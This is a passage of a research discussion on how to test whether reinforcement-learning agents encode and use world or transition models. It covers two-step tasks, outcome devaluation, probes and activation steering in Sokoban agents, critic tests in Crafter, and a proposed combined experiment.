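A researcher could give Wang and colleagues' network a report bit and train the network to bet on transitions. If it then bet well, that would show that it encodes the transition probabilities after this training, but not that it encoded them before.

The problem is serious because 0.75 is easy to learn. A learner that knew nothing about the environment could estimate it to within about 0.04 by counting the results of 100 attempts. Training a network to use a new output would normally take far more trials than that, and each trial would reward the network for learning the probability that the researcher hoped to find. Freezing the original network and training only the new output wouldn't solve this, because the new output could learn the constant 0.75, as a probe could.

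Richens and colleagues regard this effect as useful. They suggest that their theorem explains how world models could emerge during training, since an agent has to learn one to do well at enough different tasks. They also propose finding simple sets of tasks that require a world model and training more general agents on them. Nayebi's central principle is similarly that good performance across a family of tasks favours whatever predictive structure those tasks test. Both positions make sense if the aim is to build agents with models, or to know what a competent agent must contain. The effect is a problem for someone who wants to know whether reward training alone produced a model, because the test itself can affect whether the agent has one.

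One way to reduce the problem would be to train the network to choose between pairs of lotteries with stated odds, without any bets about the two-step task. The researcher would then freeze the weights and offer it a choice between a lottery and the event that a1 leads to S2. Only its first bets would count, because a recurrent network might learn from the states it observes during the test. If it switched between the two options at lottery odds close to 0.75, and a second network trained only on lotteries did not, the difference would be hard to explain unless the first network already had some estimate of the event's probability. A failure would be much weaker evidence, because the network might have an estimate that the new output can't reach, or might not have learned what the new bet refers to.

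### A model in the answers

Even an agent that bet perfectly from the start might not use a transition model to choose its actions. With 100 attempts, there are 101 bets about a1, and the right answer is "more than k" for the first 75 and "at most k" for the rest. A network could store these answers as a list. The researcher would recover 0.745 from the list, although the network had never used that number in a calculation. Its choice between a1 and a2 might depend on something else.

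Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Harwood and colleagues also set aside how the agent works and measure only the information in its policy. Nayebi uses stronger language, writing that low loss forces agents to "implement" predictive structure. But Nayebi defines a predictive world model as "any internal mechanism sufficient to determine (or approximate) the test probabilities", and a list of answers to enough lottery bets would meet this definition.

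The report bit widens the gap. In the original goals, the bet is at least an action, so it comes from the same output that controls the agent's behaviour. A report bit can come from a separate part of the network, as confidence did in Phua's agent, and the part that chooses actions might never receive the information used to produce the report.

The next step is to alter the suspected model inside the network and see whether the agent's choices change to match. Richens and colleagues question this test too, arguing that expecting an agent to respond sensibly to such changes assumes that it has a causal model of the world, so using the response to prove that it has a world model risks circular reasoning. This objection is much weaker against a researcher who makes the change and checks the response than against one who takes a sensible response for granted, because the agent may fail to respond.

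## Changing the environment or the network to test for a model

An agent can get every choice and bet right by storing the answers. To test whether it works them out from a transition model, a researcher can change the environment so that stored answers become wrong, or alter the network and see whether the agent behaves differently.

### Changing the rewards

Psychologists have long run this kind of test on animals. In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, as Akam and colleagues describe it, an animal learns to press one lever for one flavour of food pellet and a second lever for another. Next, the experimenters make one flavour unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness away from the levers. They then let the animal press again but deliver no food, so it can't learn from new results. An animal that knows which lever produces which flavour will prefer the lever for the flavour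 it still likes, while one that has only stored how rewarding each lever was has no reason to. Animals usually pass this test early in training but can stop passing it after a lot of practice.

The equivalent test is easy to run in the example environment. Suppose a Q-learning agent has trained with S2 always the better state, so it stores 0.7 for a1, 0.3 for a2, 0.9 for S2 and 0.1 for S3. The researcher swaps the rewards of S2 and S3, then puts the agent directly into each state until it learns their new values, 0.1 for S2 and 0.9 for S3, without letting it choose a1 or a2. When the agent next chooses between a1 and a2, it still picks a1 and bets 0.70 on a reward. An agent that plans with a correct transition model calculates 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 for a1 and 0.70 for a2, so it switches to a2 at once. Only the first choice and the first bets count, because the Q-learning agent starts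 to correct its values as soon as it sees what a1 now earns.

A switch shows that the agent has linked its actions to the states they lead to, but not that it simulates outcomes when it chooses, since Jensen's agent with a successor representation would also switch.

For Wang and colleagues' network, even this conclusion is too strong. The better state differed between its training episodes, so the network has already learned how to respond to a swap. If it follows the state-and-reward rule, a reward on a direct visit to S3 is enough to make it pick a2. The researcher therefore needs to change the rewards in a way that did not occur in its training. Alver and Precup would expect a recurrent agent to struggle with this, because its beliefs cover only the kinds of task it has trained on. They cite an agent that had learned to move a simulated ant forwards but couldn't move it backwards.

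An agent can also fail the test even though it has a transition model. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen and colleagues gave agents two goals, with rewards of 4 and 2. Once an agent had learned to head for the first goal, they cut that goal's reward to 1 and trained the agent only in a small area around it, which the agent couldn't leave. An agent that combined the new reward with its knowledge of the rest of the environment would start heading for the other goal from almost everywhere. MuZero, which is built around a learned model, didn't adapt effectively. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues improved the test and found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, also built around learned models, adapted poorly too.

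Wan and colleagues show how this can happen with three simple model-based agents in a grid world. All three learned the original task equally well, but only one adapted after the cut. Another had a model of single steps but updated only the value of the state it was in, so its values for states farther away never reflected the change. The third predicted two steps ahead, but on the assumption that it would keep behaving as it had before the cut. A model-free agent earned more than these two because it kept going to the first goal and collecting a reward of 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

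### Varying the transitions

Suppose a1 leads to S2 with probability 0.75 in half of the episodes and 0.25 in the other half, and a2 does the reverse. The state-and-reward rule then averages 0.50 per trial, the same as guessing, because it picks the worse action as often as the better one.

In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), researchers trained a recurrent agent on a two-step task in which the transitions could switch in this way. The agent received an extra input indicating the current setting and had to learn what the input meant. With this input, however, a fixed rule still works if it has eight entries instead of four, one for each combination of setting, second-stage state and result. An agent could learn all eight without estimating any probability.

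No such list works if the agent has to discover the setting. But the agent could still do better than chance while ignoring the states. Within an episode, one action earns a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. An agent that repeats an action after a reward and switches after no reward picks the better action on 70% of trials from the second one onwards, and averages 0.58 rewards per trial.

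The researcher can prevent this by giving the agent evidence about transitions and rewards separately. The agent first tries both actions without rewards and sees where they lead. The researcher then puts the agent directly into S2 and S3, so it learns which state gives more reward. When the agent makes its first real choice, neither action has been followed by a reward in that episode. The better action depends on where a1 usually leads and which state is better, and both differ between episodes. An agent that reliably chooses well must therefore encode and use some information about the current transitions.

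The agent still doesn't need to calculate any values. After training on many such episodes, it might keep one score for where a1 leads and another for which state gives more reward, and pick a1 whenever the two scores have the same sign. It could learn the correct reward bets for each pair of scores by averaging past rewards. This agent has a belief about the transitions, but it uses a learned rule to turn that belief into choices.

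A planning agent could also look model-free in a task like this if it revises its transition model too quickly. Akam and colleagues simulated a model-based agent that updated its transition probabilities after every trial. It behaved much like an agent with a fixed model when the updates were slow, but when they were very fast, the effects of reward and of transition type were both larger than the interaction that researchers treat as evidence of planning. With such fast updates, a single rare transition can lead the agent to predict that a1 leads to S3, so a reward there makes it repeat a1, as a model-free agent would.

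### Finding a plan inside a network

Varied transitions also let the researcher train a probe to read the current setting from the network's activity, which isn't possible if the transition probability is constant. The researcher can compare this probe with one trained only on the network's current input, and then alter the activity so that the first probe reads the opposite setting. If the agent uses this information, its choice should reverse.

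Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, took both steps with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers, each updating three times before every move. After 250 million steps of training with a model-free actor-critic algorithm, it solved 97.3% of new puzzles. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. By this definition, an agent can plan without a separate, built-in model.

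Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from these numbers which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of actual pushes it predicts, and has a maximum of 1. In the middle layer, the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. Probes given only the contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When both kinds of probe were also given the eight surrounding squares, those using the network's numbers scored 0.93 to 0.94 and those using the board scored 0.40 to 0.42.

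Together, the predictions for all the squares look like a plan, with routes connecting boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate, as they should if the network was using the time to improve them. In one puzzle, the planned route for a box first went down a corridor that the box would have blocked, but soon afterwards changed to a longer route. The agent also seemed to form new plans when walls appeared or disappeared partway through a puzzle, but the evidence for this consists of selected examples.

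To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table compares how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route with how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size instead.

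| Layer altered | Agent's path: probe's patterns | Agent's path: random patterns | Box's route: probe's patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked about 30% of the time in most cases, so disturbing the short route sometimes diverts the agent. But the probes' patterns worked far more often, which is strong evidence that the agent's moves depend on what the probes found.

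The probes detected a plan, though, not a transition model. They predict what the agent will do and where the boxes will go as a result. A transition model would also cover actions the agent doesn't intend to take. The network presumably needs something that predicts the effects of pushes to revise a bad plan, but these probes don't identify it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of it in the weights of another Sokoban network with the same design. Some of the network's channels, which hold one number per square, each stand for a direction. A high value at a square means the network expects to push a box from there in that direction. The weights pass this activity to the square where the push would leave the box, and other signals stop it at walls and targets. The weights therefore encode what a push does to a box's position.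 When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. Their main results are for one network, but they found the same mechanisms in four others.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim only to have found "some components of a transition model". They add that the same activity resembles stored values in some ways, because positive signals spread along a path from the targets and negative ones from obstacles. Sokoban also has no random transitions, so a network can plan in it by learning where each push leads, without representing a probability such as 0.75.

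### Objections to probes

A probe with enough parameters might compute the plan itself, even if the network doesn't represent one. Bush and colleagues answer this objection fairly well. Their smallest probes had only 160 parameters, and probes of the same size did badly when given the board instead of the network's activations.

A more serious objection, from Taufeeque and colleagues, is that probes pick out whatever predicts the agent's behaviour, whether or not it causes that behaviour. They argue that earlier Sokoban probes gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. Altering the channels they had identified changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases for box movements and 53.2% for the agent's own movements, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% when activity was altered with probes. An imprecise probe can thus make a network seem less dependent on its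 plan than it is. But this doesn't undermine Bush and colleagues' positive results, because altering merely correlated activity wouldn't have steered the agent so much better than random patterns did.

Researchers can also test for a model by deleting activity in the network. Taufeeque and colleagues erased the activity carried over from the previous step in the 59 channels that hold the plan, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't explain the difference. Phua's removal of a self-model ruined the agent's confidence reports but hardly affected its decisions, which shows why researchers must measure behaviour after a deletion.

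Researchers who look for a plan don't always find the one they hypothesized. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stored its plan as a list of moves, and rejected the idea. If it did, probes should have been able to read off its action two, three or more steps ahead, but they did only slightly better than probes given only the board.

When a probe finds nothing, the network may still represent the information in a form that a simple probe can't detect. If an alteration has no effect, the network may have a second copy of the information that the researcher missed. Even a clear success in the two-step task wouldn't prove that the agent plans. If an agent keeps the two scores described above and a researcher reverses the one for transitions, the agent's choice will also reverse, even though it has never calculated a value from that score.

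### Changing what the agent sees

Changing an agent's observations is simpler than changing its network's activity. Naderi, Akherati and Chen changed observations in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, for *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026). They took situations that a trained actor-critic agent had met, changed one or two items in each observation, and recorded how the critic's estimate of future reward changed.

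In Crafter, the agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. A critic that has learned this rule should value a situation with both a diamond and the pickaxe above the same situation with only one of them or neither. The critic did so in 95.61% of 3,483 situations. In the equivalent test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, it valued having both most highly in 87.67% of 6,567 situations. It also valued a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, above an unripe one in 99.31% of 1,883 situations. Random rankings would succeed 25% of the time in the diamond and iron tests and 50% of the time in the plant test.

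Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains a world model. If that means a transition model, their results don't establish it. Every situation with a diamond came from just before the agent collected it. A critic that had averaged the rewards following such situations would value the combination of diamond and pickaxe highly without predicting what happens next. The critic does encode a rule about when rewards are available, which is more than a simple association between diamonds and reward.

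The critic had also learned a cruder pattern, that a full inventory means few rewards are left. Replacing an early inventory with a late one lowered the critic's estimate at both early and late points in 89.1% of 10,000 episodes. As a result, the critic typically valued stone less when the agent had the wood pickaxe needed to collect it than when the agent didn't. These results come from one trained agent. They also concern only its critic, so they can't show what the actor uses.

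### An experiment that combines the tests

A two-step task could include a late reward change, varied transitions, and both kinds of bet. One arXiv search in October 2026 found no such experiment, and no study in which a trained agent appeared to bet on transitions within a two-step task. The search didn't cover PubMed or the wider web, so someone may have run such an experiment.

In each training episode of the proposed experiment, a1 leads to S2 with probability 0.75 or 0.25, and a2 does the reverse. S2 and S3 each have a dial that shows the current chance of a reward there, which the agent can read only when it is in that state. An episode has three stages:

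1. The agent takes each action ten times without rewards and sees where it leads.
2. The researcher puts the agent in S2 and then in S3. One dial shows 0.9 and the other 0.1.
3. The agent chooses between a1 and a2 for a series of rewarded trials. On some trials the researcher picks the action, and the agent chooses between the reward that follows and a lottery with known odds.

In separate episodes, the agent starts in S2 or S3 with the dial at any setting and bets on a reward there, so it learns to read the whole dial. It learns how transition bets work from two other actions, which lead to states without rewards. The agent therefore never receives a reward in training for a correct bet on where a1 or a2 leads.

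The researcher then freezes the weights and runs a test episode in which a1 leads to S2 with probability 0.75. The dials show 0.1 in S2 and 0.9 in S3, so a2 is the better action. After the rewarded trials comes the late change. The researcher puts the agent back in S2, where the dial now shows 0.9, and in S3, where it shows 0.5. In training, the agent never had to choose between a1 and a2 with this pair of dials. The correct bets are now

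after a1: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80

after a2: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60

The researcher records the agent's first choice and its bets before the agent sees another result of either action. The researcher also restores the network's activity between offers.

The table gives predictions for four kinds of agent. The *stored-value agent* learns the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. The *belief-state agent* tracks where a1 usually leads and which state gives more reward, and uses a rule learned in training to turn these beliefs into choices and bets. The *planner* calculates values from its transition model and the dials. The last agent has a correct transition model in one part of its network, but uses stored values to choose actions and bet on rewards.

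| Measurement | Stored values | Belief-state policy | Planner | Unused model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, before either action has earned a reward | Chance | a2 | a2 | Chance |
| Reward bets on a1 and a2 at that point | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Bet that a1 leads to S2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| First choice after the late change | a2 | a1 | a1 | a2 |
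| Reward bets on a1 and a2 after the late change | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Effect of then reversing the network's transition estimate | No estimate to reverse | Switches to a2 | Switches to a2 and bets 0.60 and 0.80 | Only the transition bet changes, to 0.25 |

Of the behaviours in the table, only the transition bet distinguishes an unused model from no model. The belief-state agent and the planner make the same choices throughout and differ only in their reward bets after the late change. The belief-state agent treats the new dials as the familiar case in which S2 gives more reward, so it makes the bets that were right in that case. A real network might instead base its bets on the difference between the dials, which is now half as large as in training. It would then bet 0.60 and 0.40, which is still clearly different from 0.80 and 0.60.

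If the agent's bets after the change are wrong, the researcher should check how it bets once it is in S2 or S3. For example, if it bets 0.9 in S2, 0.5 in S3 and 0.75 on a1 leading to S2, but 0.70 on a reward after a1, it has all the numbers it needs but doesn't combine them. If it bets wrongly in S2 or S3, it may have misread the dials, and its bet on a reward after a1 is little evidence about planning.

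The transition bets remain the weakest part of the design, because practicing them with the other two actions could teach the network to track where actions lead, and it might then do the same for a1 and a2. The researcher should therefore run the choice and reward-bet tests on a copy of the network that has never trained on transition bets. A correct first choice by this copy would show that it used information about the current transitions without that training.

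The difference between the belief-state agent and the planner also depends on how much training they get. A network trained on hundreds of different pairs of dials might place the right bets for any new pair. Its behaviour would then match the planner's, even if it had learned to bet by averaging rewards. If its bets were also right for transition probabilities absent from its training, and changed by the right amount whenever a researcher altered its transition estimate, it would in effect be calculating the planner's weighted sum. There would then be little reason to deny that it used a transition model.
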